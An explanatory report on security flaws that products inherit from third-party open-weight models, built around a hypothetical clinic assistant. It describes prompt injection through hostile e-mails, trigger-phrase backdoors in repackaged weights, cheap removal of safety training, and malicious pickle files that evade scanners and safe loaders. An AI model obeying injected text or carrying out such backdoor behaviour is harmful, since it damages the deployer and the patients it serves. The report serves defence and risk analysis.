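# Unintended security vulnerabilities in applications built on third-party open-weight models

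## What a product takes in when it is built on an open-weight model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. The best-known ones are language models, which take in and produce text, and companies build them into help desks, coding tools and office software. The weights come from an original developer such as Alibaba, Meta or DeepSeek, often through other people who have altered them. Whoever runs the model, usually inside a product, is the deployer. A deployer can take in security flaws along with the model, some accidental and some introduced by an outsider. These are usually called unintended vulnerabilities because the deployer does not want them, unlike harm that a deployer sets out to cause.

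NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, describes weights in its 2024 report on open-weight models as the numbers a model learns in training, which determine what output it gives for an input. A mid-sized model has several billion of them, and an engineer can tell almost nothing from reading them.

An open-weight release also guarantees less than an open-source one. Gillin (2026) points out in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that developers do not necessarily publish the training data, source code or training methods, and that some licences restrict commercial use. The missing training data probably matters most for security, because a deployer can have all of a model's weights without knowing which examples produced them.

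### Calling a model and holding one

The alternative is a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights and offers access through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Customers send text to the developer, which runs the model on its own machines and returns an answer. The developer can filter text in both directions, watch for abuse, quickly swap in a repaired model or close an account.

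Most of that is lost once the weights are public. People can customise the model beyond anything its developer planned, as NTIA notes, and the developer can neither withdraw the weights nor moderate their use. Even if a website removes the file, people who already have it can share it elsewhere. Deployers can also run the model on their own or rented machines without sharing data with the developer, which is attractive in healthcare and finance. But without that data, nobody at the original developer will notice when an attacker starts probing the product.

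In a halfway arrangement, a hosting company downloads the open-weight model, runs it and sells access through its own API, so the deployer never handles the file. The host is then responsible for fixing flaws in the loading software, but any problem with the weights still reaches the deployer.

### What is in the download

Most deployers get their model from a model hub, a website that hosts models for download. Gillin puts the number of models on the best-known hub, Hugging Face, at more than 3 million. A language model there usually comes as a folder of files, though some formats pack everything into one. The folder holds:

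- The weights, by far the largest part. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 7 billion weights fill about 14 gigabytes.
- A configuration file, which records the model's dimensions: how many layers of calculation it has, how wide they are, how large its vocabulary is. Without it the loading software would not know how to arrange the weights.
- The tokenizer, a table and a set of rules for cutting text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and giving each one a number. It also reserves some tokens as markers, for instance for the end of a message.
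- The chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the single long text the model reads. It inserts the markers that show where the deployer's instructions stop and a user's message begins, and it runs at every request.
- Sometimes, program code. If a model has a new design that the standard libraries do not support, its developer may include Python files, which run on the deployer's machine when the model loads, provided the deployer has allowed this.

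The chat template and bundled code are programs, so a deployer who downloads them is installing somebody else's software, even though people naturally think of a model as data.

None of this can answer a question until the deployer adds software to run it. An inference server, such as vLLM, llama.cpp or Ollama, loads the weights into memory and responds to requests, using many general-purpose libraries. The deployer then writes an application around the server that supplies the standing instructions, the documents the model may draw on, and often some tools, which are functions such as "send an e-mail" or "look up an order". A model that can act through tools is called an agent. The model itself only produces text. When that text has the form of a tool request, the application carries it out with whatever permissions the deployer has granted, so those permissions limit what a bad output can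 do.

In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) tried to trace these parts for 3,859 applications on Hugging Face. The libraries were fairly easy to trace because programmers list them in a standard file. Counting the further libraries that those libraries need, there were 8,862. The models were harder to trace. Only 2,008 of the applications stated which models they used, so for nearly half of the sample an outsider could not learn this from the listing. Only 308 mentioned a dataset directly. Companies may well keep better records than this, since anyone can publish an application on Hugging Face.

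### Changing a model

Few deployers use a model exactly as its developer published it. One way to change a model is fine-tuning, which trains the finished model further on new examples. This adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the wanted answers more probable. Full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model produces another 14 gigabytes of weights.

An adapter achieves a similar result with fewer resources. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model's weights are stored in large matrices. In a model of this size, a typical matrix W might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two smaller matrices, B (4,096 × 16) and A (16 × 4,096). The model then uses W + BA in place of W (implementations usually also multiply BA by a constant). B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% as many as W, so the adapter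 is a small file that people can share and swap separately from the model.

Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. The simplest version replaces each weight w with a small whole number q and a scale s that many weights share, so that w ≈ s × q. With 4 bits, q can take 16 values, say −8 to 7. If s is 0.01, a weight of 0.034 becomes q = 3, and the inference server reads it back as 0.03. Seven billion weights shrink from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, plus a little for the scales. The billions of tiny rounding errors produce a slightly different model from the one the original developer tested.

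Quantisation, pruning (removing parameters) and merging several models into one need no new data. NTIA observes that customising a model takes far less skill and computing power than training one from scratch. Many people therefore do it, and some republish the results. A repackager is anyone who republishes a model after converting, compressing, merging or retraining it. Ma and colleagues found that 42.8% of the models in their collection relied on other models. Several people can fine-tune a model in turn before it reaches a product.

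### A clinic's assistant

Suppose a clinic wants help with its post. A contractor picks a 7-billion-parameter model and downloads a repackager's 4-bit version from a model hub because it fits on the clinic's only graphics card. The contractor trains an adapter on old appointment correspondence and sets up an inference server in the back office so that patients' messages never leave the building. The assistant reads patients' e-mails and can write to the appointment calendar.

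A patient e-mails a clinic to move a Tuesday appointment. The clinic's application fetches the e-mail and combines it with the clinic's instructions, its opening hours and the free slots. The chat template joins these into one text, and the tokenizer turns the text into numbers. The inference server runs the numbers through the model's weights to calculate the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After dozens of rounds, the new text contains a request for the calendar tool to cancel the Tuesday appointment and book Thursday at ten. The application then makes the change.

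A system's attack surface is the set of all points where an outside attacker can affect it. An outside attacker is anyone other than the deployer who exploits or plants a flaw. The clinic's attack surface is larger than it looks. Anyone who knows the e-mail address can send text to the model, and the assistant accepts any sentence, whereas an ordinary booking form would accept only a name and a date. The original developer and the repackager both had access to the weights before the clinic did, so either could have planted a flaw in them. The inference server and its libraries also have flaws, which anyone who can reach the machine over the network could exploit. The adapter is exposed too, because the contractor trained it on correspondence written partly by patients.

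### How widely products use these models

The clinic's model is an ordinary size. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which covers about 1,500 leading open language models, finds that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters account for 33.8% of downloads from Hugging Face, and those under 10 billion for about three-quarters. Together, the models covered were downloaded over 3 billion times between November 2023 and March 2026. The download count that the report breaks down by region reached 2.04 billion, six times the figure a year earlier.

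Three billion downloads represent far fewer than three billion deployments. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, so automated software tests, bots and repeated fetches inflate the number, especially for small models. The count also misses some deployments, because a company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand servers adds only one download.

Traffic is a closer measure of actual use. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers requests that production applications send to models through the company's gateway. Open-weight models handled 11% of those tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June. Gillin puts the share at 7% in December 2025 and 56% in August, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported in October that it had passed 70%. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows that the share on a separate marketplace for model access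 rose from 31% to 78% in the year to late November.

Open-weight models are clearly gaining ground, but their share of tokens is a poor measure of how many products use them. On OpenRouter, where closed models still take nearly three-quarters of the money spent, an average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens in October, against about 3,500 for a person's. A few busy coding agents can therefore outweigh many small products like the clinic's. In June, open-weight models had 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only roughly one in eight of its enterprise customers was running one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

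These figures also cover only models that somebody else hosts, so they leave out a clinic that runs a model on its own server. Lambert and Brand hold that downloads and usage data show the same trends, which seems right for the broad picture but less so for single model families. Meta's Llama models had 476 million downloads by March 2026, second only to Alibaba's Qwen, yet their share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter had fallen to zero by August 2025. Some of the downloaded copies are presumably still running on private machines.

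The best evidence on self-hosting comes from Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, which examined hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that 63% of organisations ran AI models themselves, and that Wiz regards its figures as lower bounds. (The 90% in Wiz's *Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of AI in the Cloud Report* is for self-hosted AI software, a broader category.) Of the organisations that host models, 68% got at least some of them inside third-party software, and 18% got them only that way. If these figures are right, about one organisation in nine runs models only because they came with other products. Such an organisation didn't choose the models and may not know it has them, so it seems unlikely to check them.

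The survey firm SlashData found that 79% of developers adding AI functions to their applications use open models. Many of these projects stall before production, and the developers complain mainly about hosting, serving, upgrades and tooling, and less about the quality of the models. These are roughly the jobs a closed provider would have done for them, and security depends on most of them.

### Who supplies the controls

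In October 2026 Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA published a joint paper on this shift of work. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The paper offers companies a common classification of risks, evaluations, and controls. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, lists its five risk categories as cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias, which are divided into 30 narrower risk types.

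All five categories would apply at the clinic. A hostile e-mail that causes the assistant to wipe the calendar is a cybersecurity problem, and a reply that gives one patient's details to another is a data protection problem. Invented medical advice would fall under content. If a receptionist stops checking the bookings because the assistant is usually right, that falls under human and AI interaction, and if patients who write poor English get worse appointment times, that is bias. Unintended vulnerabilities lie mainly in the first two categories, though an attacker who controls the assistant's output can cause harm in any of them.

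Microsoft and NVIDIA write, "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk." They argue that risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. Both companies have a stake in that conclusion, especially NVIDIA, which bought Hugging Face in September for nearly $13 billion, as Gillin notes. The argument still holds. If the clinic had used a closed model, that model would have received the same e-mails and could have made mistakes in the same calendar.

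Using an open-weight model changes who provides the protection. Closed models often come with guardrails and security monitoring from the provider, Markovic explains, while open-weight models often arrive as bare files. The weights include any caution the original developer trained into them, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, warns that people can remove such safeguards quickly and cheaply, and a repackager may have weakened them without meaning to. The paper therefore advises establishing a file's origin before testing its behaviour. The original developer's filters and monitoring don't come with the file, so somebody at the clinic has to screen incoming e-mail, restrict what the calendar tool will accept, keep and read logs, and install updates to the inference server. The contractor may have moved on to another job by then, unless the contract says otherwise.

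## Deployers, attackers and the argument that unintended flaws are easier to prevent

In 2024 two US agencies were fairly hopeful about how much of this protection a small deployer can realistically provide. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure, argued that it is easier to build in protection against harms the deployer does not want than against harms the deployer seeks. NTIA then took up this argument in its report on open-weight models.

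### What the two agencies claimed

In the blog post *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, CISA officials Cable and Black summarise the agency's response to NTIA's request for public comments on open-weight models. They distinguish harms the deployer intends, such as cyberattacks or non-consensual sexual images, from those the deployer does not want. Their example of an unwanted harm is a security vulnerability in a model that a critical infrastructure operator runs.

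Cable and Black expect malicious deployers to get around many of the protections in a model, so against deliberate misuse they also recommend measures outside the model, such as support for victims and software that resists attack whatever tools the attacker has. They are more optimistic about harms the deployer doesn't want. Because the deployer also wants to prevent these harms, they write, "building protections against risks into models is more readily possible".

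NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) covers the subject in three sentences. NTIA writes that an open-weight model could introduce unintentional vulnerabilities into an application, but that "it is more readily possible to prevent these types of harms" than harms the deployer intends. This claim is stronger than Cable and Black's, because a developer can build in a protection that fails to prevent the harm. CISA's formal response seems to have been more cautious than either. A footnote in NTIA's *Public Safety*, the online version of the chapter, quotes CISA as saying that developers and deployers "can take steps to mitigate" unwanted harms and that this "may address" vulnerabilities, but the quoted passage doesn't compare how difficult different harms are to prevent.

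NTIA cites only CISA's response and design guidance for the claim, not measurements. The report also leaves out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which excludes the clinic's model and most of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted. The reasoning depends little on size, though, so if it holds for large models it should hold for small ones.

### The argument step by step

Neither agency spells out its reasoning in full. A fair reconstruction would be:

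1. Once the weights are public, the deployer decides which protections stay in place.
2. A deployer who seeks a harm will remove any protection that prevents it, and usually can.
3. A deployer who does not want the harm has no such motive, and has some reason to keep safeguards on, follow guidance and install fixes.
4. So a protection is more likely to be in place when the deployer does not want the harm.
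5. A protection that is in place works about as well against unwanted harms as against deliberate misuse.
6. Therefore unwanted harms are easier to prevent.

Premises 1 and 2 are well supported. NTIA cites a 2023 experiment, *BadLlama* by Gade and colleagues, that trained the safety features out of a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama for less than $200 without reducing the model's performance.

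The step from 3 to 4 is weaker because it infers what deployers do from what they want. Premise 5 is also doubtful, because the two kinds of harm often call for different protections. The clinic needs a model that refuses to write scam letters if it wants to stop its own staff from producing them. To stop a stranger's e-mail from wiping the calendar, it needs either a model that can distinguish a patient's request from an attacker's instruction or an application that limits the damage when the model cannot. If nobody has a reliable way of doing this, the clinic will remain vulnerable even though it wants to prevent the attack. The argument does show that preventing unintended flaws involves one fewer obstacle, since deployers don't have to be persuaded to want it.

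### Secure by design

Both agencies appeal to what CISA calls "secure by design". CISA and partner agencies (2023), in *Overview: Vulnerable by design*, define it as building a product so that it gives reasonable protection against attackers who try to reach devices, data and connected infrastructure. "Secure by default" means that the product resists common attacks as delivered, with no extra charge or work for the customer. The agencies compare this to the seat belts in every new car. They want manufacturers to take responsibility for how secure their customers are, and they apply the same principles to AI models, with some adjustments.

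Cable and Black imagine a developer who builds a model to resist common classes of vulnerability and trains it on public data, so that others can look for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off).

This approach is somewhat at odds with the simple version of the argument. The agencies want to move the burden of security to manufacturers because customers handle it badly. IT staff are overloaded, settings are wrong and patches are installed late. Nearly all of these customers would rather not have the vulnerability, so CISA's own guidance gives a reason to doubt that willing deployers will act. The argument is more convincing for protections that come with the model, because the deployer only has to leave them in place.

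It is also unclear who would count as the manufacturer of the clinic's model, since the original developer, the repackager and the contractor all contributed to it. The 2023 guidance encourages manufacturers to share what they learn from customers' deployments, but the original developer cannot see the clinic's server. CISA says secure by design aims to spare customers from having to "bolt on other security products", but a deployer who receives the model as a bare file must do something close to that.

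*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) observes that people usually treat closed models as products that they expect to be safe, while responsibility for the safety of open models is divided unclearly and without established norms. The paper recommends that developers state which precautions they have taken and which they leave to others, and that deployers check this when choosing a model. Otherwise, each party may assume that another has taken the precautions.

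### Who wants, knows and controls what

Four parties matter in the clinic's case. The entries below are typical, and real people will vary.

| Party | Wants | Knows | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Wide adoption and a good reputation | The training data and its own test results, but not who runs the model | The weights until release, and any later version |
| Repackager | Usually to make the model more convenient, occasionally to plant a flaw | What it changed, but rarely the training data | The copy it publishes |
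| Deployer (the clinic) | A useful assistant at low cost | Its patients, staff and tools, but little about the weights | Which copy it runs, the filters, the permissions and the updates |
| Outside attacker | Money, data or disruption | Whatever is public about the model and the product | Its own messages, and sometimes a file that the deployer will download |

The developer knows the most about the weights but cannot change anything on the clinic's server. The clinic can, but it has little idea what to look for in the weights. With a closed model, the provider has both the knowledge and the control, at least over the model itself.

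A repackager or original developer who plants a backdoor is also an outside attacker. The backdoor is deliberate, but it is still an unintended vulnerability because the clinic does not want it.

Other classifications can obscure this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides risks into misuse and accidents, and lists under accidents both safeguards that erode during harmless fine-tuning and base-model weaknesses that attackers can exploit. "Accident" describes the eroded safeguards well, but it is an odd word for an attack in which someone deliberately exploits another person's mistake.

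The same event can belong to both of CISA's classes. Suppose an attacker uses an open-weight model to write thousands of hostile e-mails, and one of them causes the clinic's assistant to cancel every appointment on Friday. The attacker, who deployed the first model, intended the harm, but the clinic, which deployed the second, did not. The class a harm belongs to therefore depends on which deployer is being considered. NTIA lists the use of open models to exploit other AI models among the risks of misuse, so the agencies had this kind of case in mind.

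Because the clinic is a willing deployer, its opponent does not normally hold the server's password, but can still study the product and adapt.

### Four conditions

A willing deployer can close a flaw discovered after installation only if four conditions hold:

- The deployer can learn of the flaw.
- A fix exists.
- The deployer can apply it.
- Applying it is worth the cost to the deployer.

All four have to hold, so the chances multiply. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the clinic would close the flaw in about 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 80% is only an illustration, but the example shows how a fairly competent deployer could still leave most flaws open.

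The last condition needs closer examination because the harm often falls on other people. If the clinic considered only its own finances, it would pay for a repair when C < p × D, where C is the cost of the repair, p is the chance that somebody exploits the flaw, and D is the damage to the clinic. Suppose the repair costs $2,000, the chance is 5% and the clinic would lose $20,000. The clinic's expected loss is $1,000, which is less than the cost of the repair. If patients would lose another $100,000 in total, the expected loss to everyone is 5% of $120,000, or $6,000, three times the cost of the repair. The clinic may therefore leave the flaw open even if it sincerely wants no harm. Fines and liability raise D, which narrows the gap between the clinic's expected loss and everyone's.

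An easy case would be a bug in the clinic's inference server that lets anyone on the building's network read recent messages. A researcher reports it, and the maintainers publish a warning and a corrected version. The contractor subscribes to such warnings, installs the new version overnight and tests it with a few e-mails. All four conditions hold. Such flaws resemble those in other software, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends familiar defences, including dependency scanning, inventories of components and isolated environments for loading models. Even here, the clinic depends on one person reading the warning. If the contractor has left and nobody else subscribes, the first condition fails and nobody installs the corrected version.

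The hard case is a backdoor in the repackager's 4-bit weights. Whenever an e-mail contains a certain phrase, the assistant cancels the day's appointments.

The clinic is unlikely to notice the backdoor, because the assistant behaves normally until it receives the trigger phrase. After the security company ProjectDiscovery built its own backdoored model, its researchers wrote that "almost nothing you run today would notice", Markovic reports. According to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), scanning the hub's files isn't enough either, because the risks persist in the code that developers build on vulnerable models.

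There is also no obvious fix. The repackager won't publish one, and the original developer has nothing to fix because its version was never faulty. The clinic could obtain that version and compress it again, but the adapter might then need retraining, and the clinic no longer has a contractor to do it. The expense is also hard to justify for a flaw that the clinic has no particular reason to suspect. All four conditions are therefore in doubt.

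Once somebody had found the flaw, a closed provider would be better at applying a fix. Tse and colleagues point out that a host can roll out a repair to everyone, while a repair to an open-weight model works only if downstream developers adopt it.

The clinic can still reduce the harm without knowing that the backdoor exists. Its application could let each e-mail cancel at most one appointment, which must belong to the sender. That rule would limit the damage from a backdoor, a hostile message or an honest mistake. This example supports the agencies' argument fairly well, because a careful deployer can adopt the rule in an afternoon, whereas a deployer who wanted to cause chaos would leave it out. So NTIA's claim is more plausible if it means that deployers can limit the resulting harm than if it means that they can find and remove every flaw.

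### What open weights add to the risk

A harm can be easy to prevent and still be more common because of open weights, so the size of the added risk is a separate matter. Kapoor and colleagues call it marginal risk: the extent to which open models increase risk to society beyond closed models or existing technology, such as web search. They developed the idea for intentional misuse, and their procedure has six steps:

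1. Identify the threat and the likely attackers.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Judge how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The risk an open model adds depends on what is already available. A model that explains something dangerous adds little if an encyclopaedia explains it equally well. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Their preliminary assessment, in February 2024, was that open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities but considerable risk in fake sexual images. They expected such judgements to change as models and defences improved.

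NTIA uses a narrower test, because it had to advise on whether the government should restrict open weights. It counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, from other technology or smaller models, and from open models already released. NTIA adds that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to release another. Tse and colleagues point out that each new release may add only a little risk while the total grows substantially.

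NTIA does not apply the first part of this test in its three sentences on unintended vulnerabilities. It establishes that an open-weight model could introduce flaws, which is also true of a closed model.

Kapoor and colleagues based their steps on threat modelling in computer security, so they are fairly easy to apply to unintended flaws. If the clinic's assistant is compared with the same product built on a closed model, the risk from hostile e-mails mostly cancels out, since they would reach either version. The open-weight version adds risks from the repackager, from having a server to maintain and from losing the provider's filters and monitoring. It also removes some risks, because a breach at the provider cannot expose patients' messages and the model won't change without the clinic's knowledge.

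The added risks are different when the model is compared with an ordinary software library. Libraries also come from strangers, depend on other people's work and need updates, so using a model adds less to the clinic's maintenance burden. But the model is more opaque. A programmer can usually read the faulty line in an open-source library and replace it, whereas a model has no line that corresponds to "cancel Friday's appointments when this phrase appears". A library also has a more definite job, which makes wrong behaviour easier to recognise. The bug in the inference server is therefore an added risk compared with a closed model, but an ordinary one compared with other software that the clinic might run.

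The effect across many deployers is less certain. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that open models could make shared failures less severe, because people customise them in ways that make them behave differently. Tse and colleagues worry that a few open base models will spread the same flaws to the many applications built on them. The second point seems to matter more for security, because two customised models can give very different answers and still have the same backdoor from a model they were both built on. But thousands of products that call one closed model share its weaknesses too, so it isn't clear that openness adds to this risk. A problem more distinctive to open models is that nobody can repair all the copies at once.

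### Deployers who fit neither class well

Cable and Black describe their division in two slightly different ways. At one point they ask whether the deployer intends the harm or seeks to prevent it. Elsewhere they describe unwanted harms as those the deployer does not desire. Many deployers neither intend a harm nor try to prevent it, and only the second, looser wording covers them.

Some deployers are careless. A clinic that leaves its inference server open to the internet does not want a break-in, but the server is still exposed. NTIA mentions "irresponsible" users alongside malicious ones when it discusses how open weights could endanger the public. Careless deployers tend to leave the settings alone, so safer defaults help them. Secure by design would probably help this group most.

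An indifferent deployer is harder to help. Suppose a company sells a cheap appointment assistant to hundreds of clinics, knows that it sometimes mixes up patients' details, and has decided that complaints cost less than repairs. The company meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. Better warnings and simpler updates would achieve little, but a fine or the loss of a large customer might change its decision. A default filter also gives weaker protection, since the company may switch it off if it slows the product down.

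Some deployers remove safeguards for lawful reasons. Kapoor and colleagues cite research by Park and colleagues (2022), who needed a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. Security teams have a similar need when they imitate attackers to test defences, and NTIA considers lawful access to models with offensive abilities important for that work. These deployers remove protections, as premise 2 predicts malicious deployers will, but they do not want anyone to break into their systems. Whether their systems become more vulnerable depends on which protections they remove. Training a model to stop refusing requests for attack code does not necessarily make it more likely to follow instructions hidden in an email, although a crude method could do both.

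The larger risk comes when security teams share the models they have altered. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't need the skill to strip safeguards, because they can download a version that a more capable team has already altered. They are concerned with misuse, but the clinic could also end up with such a model by accident. A contractor looking for a small, fast model could pick one whose safeguards a security team had removed for good reason. If the contractor missed the note about its purpose and used it to handle patients' e-mail, the clinic would be running a model without safeguards and wouldn't have chosen to.

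## Flaws in the software that loads and runs the model

Before the clinic's assistant can read an e-mail, the inference server has to load the model from a file into memory. With some file formats, loading the model also runs any code that the file's creator put there. If the clinic loads an attacker's file, the attacker can take over the machine before the model generates any text.

### How opening a file can run a program

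Most machine-learning software uses the programming language Python, which has a built-in method called pickle for saving objects to disk. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) traces pickle's dominance to 2018, when PyTorch, a leading library for building and running models, made it the official format.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. A small interpreter inside Python carries them out in order and keeps its intermediate results in a pile called the stack. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe the instructions that matter for security. In simplified form, a model loads like this:

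1. The interpreter reaches an import instruction, which names a Python function, and fetches that function.
2. It reads the function's arguments, for instance the shape of a matrix and where to find its numbers.
3. It reaches a call instruction, runs the function on those arguments and puts the result on the stack.
4. After many such rounds it reaches a stop instruction and returns whatever is on top of the stack as the finished model.

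In a harmless file, the function in step 1 might build a matrix. But ordinary pickle accepts the name of almost any function on the machine, including one that passes commands to the operating system. A malicious file names that function, supplies a command as the argument and calls it. The command runs with all the permissions of the program that opened the file. Researchers have found files on Hugging Face that steal passwords or open a "reverse shell", a connection through which the attacker can type more commands.

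A model file that contains hostile instructions can still produce a working model, so a deployer who tries it out may see nothing wrong. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) inserted such instructions into working models and checked that the results still loaded without errors.

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to remove this danger. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each matrix's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions. Everything after the header is numbers. A matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights at 16 bits each must take up 33,554,432 bytes, so the loader can check the positions against the shape and copy the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, which leaves an attacker nowhere to put a command. (The attacker can still choose harmful weights, which is a different problem.)

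Pickle is less common among new models but still in use. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found them in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The drop is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the earlier count included old repositories, many of which are still in use. Developers of the best-known language models now publish in safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found that people who fine-tune those models sometimes add a pickle file of their training settings.

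### Safe-loading modes and how they failed

Another approach is to keep pickle but restrict what it can import. PyTorch's restricted loader, enabled with `weights_only=True`, permits a short list of functions and stops if a file names any other. PyTorch 1.13 introduced it as an option, and version 2.6 made it the default. Before version 2.6, the loader protected only developers who knew to turn it on.

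The restriction also blocks some harmless models. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% had at least one model the restricted loader would block. Some libraries avoid this by turning the restriction off. The language library flair does so inside its own loading function, so a developer who calls that function may not know that the default restriction is off.

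The restricted loader also had a serious flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier a malicious file could run commands even with the restriction on. It rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. In OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, the researcher who reported the flaw notes that PyTorch's documentation described this way of loading as safe, so developers were using it to avoid such attacks. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, found that the attack took effect when the model first ran, after loading. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, but even a careful deployer on an older version could do little except upgrade or avoid pickle.

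Keras, another widely used library, had a similar flaw that did not involve pickle. Its newer files are ZIP archives that contain a configuration file describing the model's layers. One kind of layer can hold arbitrary Python code, and Keras's "safe mode" refuses to load it. CVE-2025-1550 let attackers bypass safe mode through the configuration file. Keras used the names in that file to find and create the model's components, and an attacker could choose names that led to other functions inside the software. Loading the model could therefore run the attacker's code, even though the configuration file contained only text.

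Much of the work on Keras came from the same group in Milan. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six new flaws in loading methods that their makers promoted as secure. Each flaw allowed an attacker to run code. The paper's survey also found that names such as "safe mode" strongly affect how secure users feel. Companies rarely distribute large language models as Keras files, but the safety of any data format depends on the program that acts on the data.

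### Code and settings that come beside the weights

Safetensors stores only weights, so a model with a new design may still need its developer's Python files. Setting `trust_remote_code=True` lets those files run with the same permissions as any other program the deployer starts.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code of this kind in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Nearly two-thirds of these repositories were for text generation. They include important models such as DeepSeek-R1, the study's own example, which many people would regard as coming from a reputable source. An attacker could copy such a model, add a few lines to its Python files and publish it as an improved version, or could break into a trusted developer's account and change the original.

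Siddiq and colleagues also ran tools that look for bad programming practice. One flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, though most of its findings were minor error-handling issues. Another flagged 4.6%, and its most common serious finding was unsafe loading of further files, including pickle files. These tools detect suspicious patterns but do not prove that anyone could exploit them. Still, the result suggests that a model with safetensors weights can reintroduce pickle through its accompanying code.

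File parsers, the programs that read a format and arrange its contents in memory, can also create vulnerabilities. GGUF, the format that llama.cpp and Ollama use, stores weights together with the tokenizer's vocabulary, the chat template and other settings. It contains no pickle instructions, but its parser is written in C++, where a size error can let a file overwrite memory used by another part of the program. In CVE-2025-49847, llama.cpp converted the length of a vocabulary entry to a number type too small to hold very large values. An enormous length became negative, so it passed the check that the entry would fit. The program then copied the full entry and wrote past the end of the memory it had set aside.

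The chat template can also be a security risk because it is a small program. The library that connects llama.cpp to Python ran the template without restrictions, so a template could execute commands on the machine (CVE-2024-34359). The maintainers fixed this by running the template in a sandbox, which limits the functions it can use.

### What scanners catch

Model hubs scan uploaded files for malicious code. Hugging Face uses several scanners, including PickleScan, and shows the results beside each file. Most of these scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and check the functions it names against a list of dangerous ones, a list of harmless ones, or both.

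Attackers can get around a list of dangerous functions by using one that isn't on it. Python libraries contain many functions that call a dangerous one internally. Liu and colleagues found 133 that an attacker could use, and the best scanner they tested missed 89% of them. They also found 22 ways in which common libraries load a pickle, for example from inside a compressed archive, and existing scanners missed 19 of these entirely. Some files crashed the scanner.

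Pradhan and colleagues tested five tools in July 2026 on 3,000 malicious files, 1,000 for each of three new attacks, and 3,000 harmless ones.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Lists of dangerous and harmless functions | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | List of dangerous functions | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Short list of permitted functions | 3,000 | 2,834 |
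| PyTorch's restricted loader | List of functions that PyTorch needs | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Opens the file and watches what it does | 2,681 | 0 |

The restricted loader caught every file in two of the attacks but only 39 of 1,000 in the other. That attack requires the victim to install the attacker's Python package, which replaces a component that the loader trusts. Installing a hostile package usually compromises the victim anyway, so this result is weaker evidence against the restricted loader than it seems. It is a better reason to check the packages listed in a model's instructions before installing them.

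The absence of false alarms on harmless files should also be read with caution, because Pradhan and colleagues chose harmless models that Hugging Face's scanners had already passed, which made false alarms unlikely. Qin and colleagues tested files that mostly had no valid scan result, and PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 harmless ones it managed to scan. In Qin and colleagues' survey, all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" were harmless, and about a third of the files with a scan result were labelled "caution". A deployer who keeps seeing "caution" on harmless files will probably learn to ignore it.

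None of this covers the Python files stored alongside the weights. Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners, of the kind Hugging Face uses, on repositories with custom code. The scanners reported nothing in the code that runs when a model is loaded. They mainly inspect model files, so the lack of warnings is little evidence that the code is safe.

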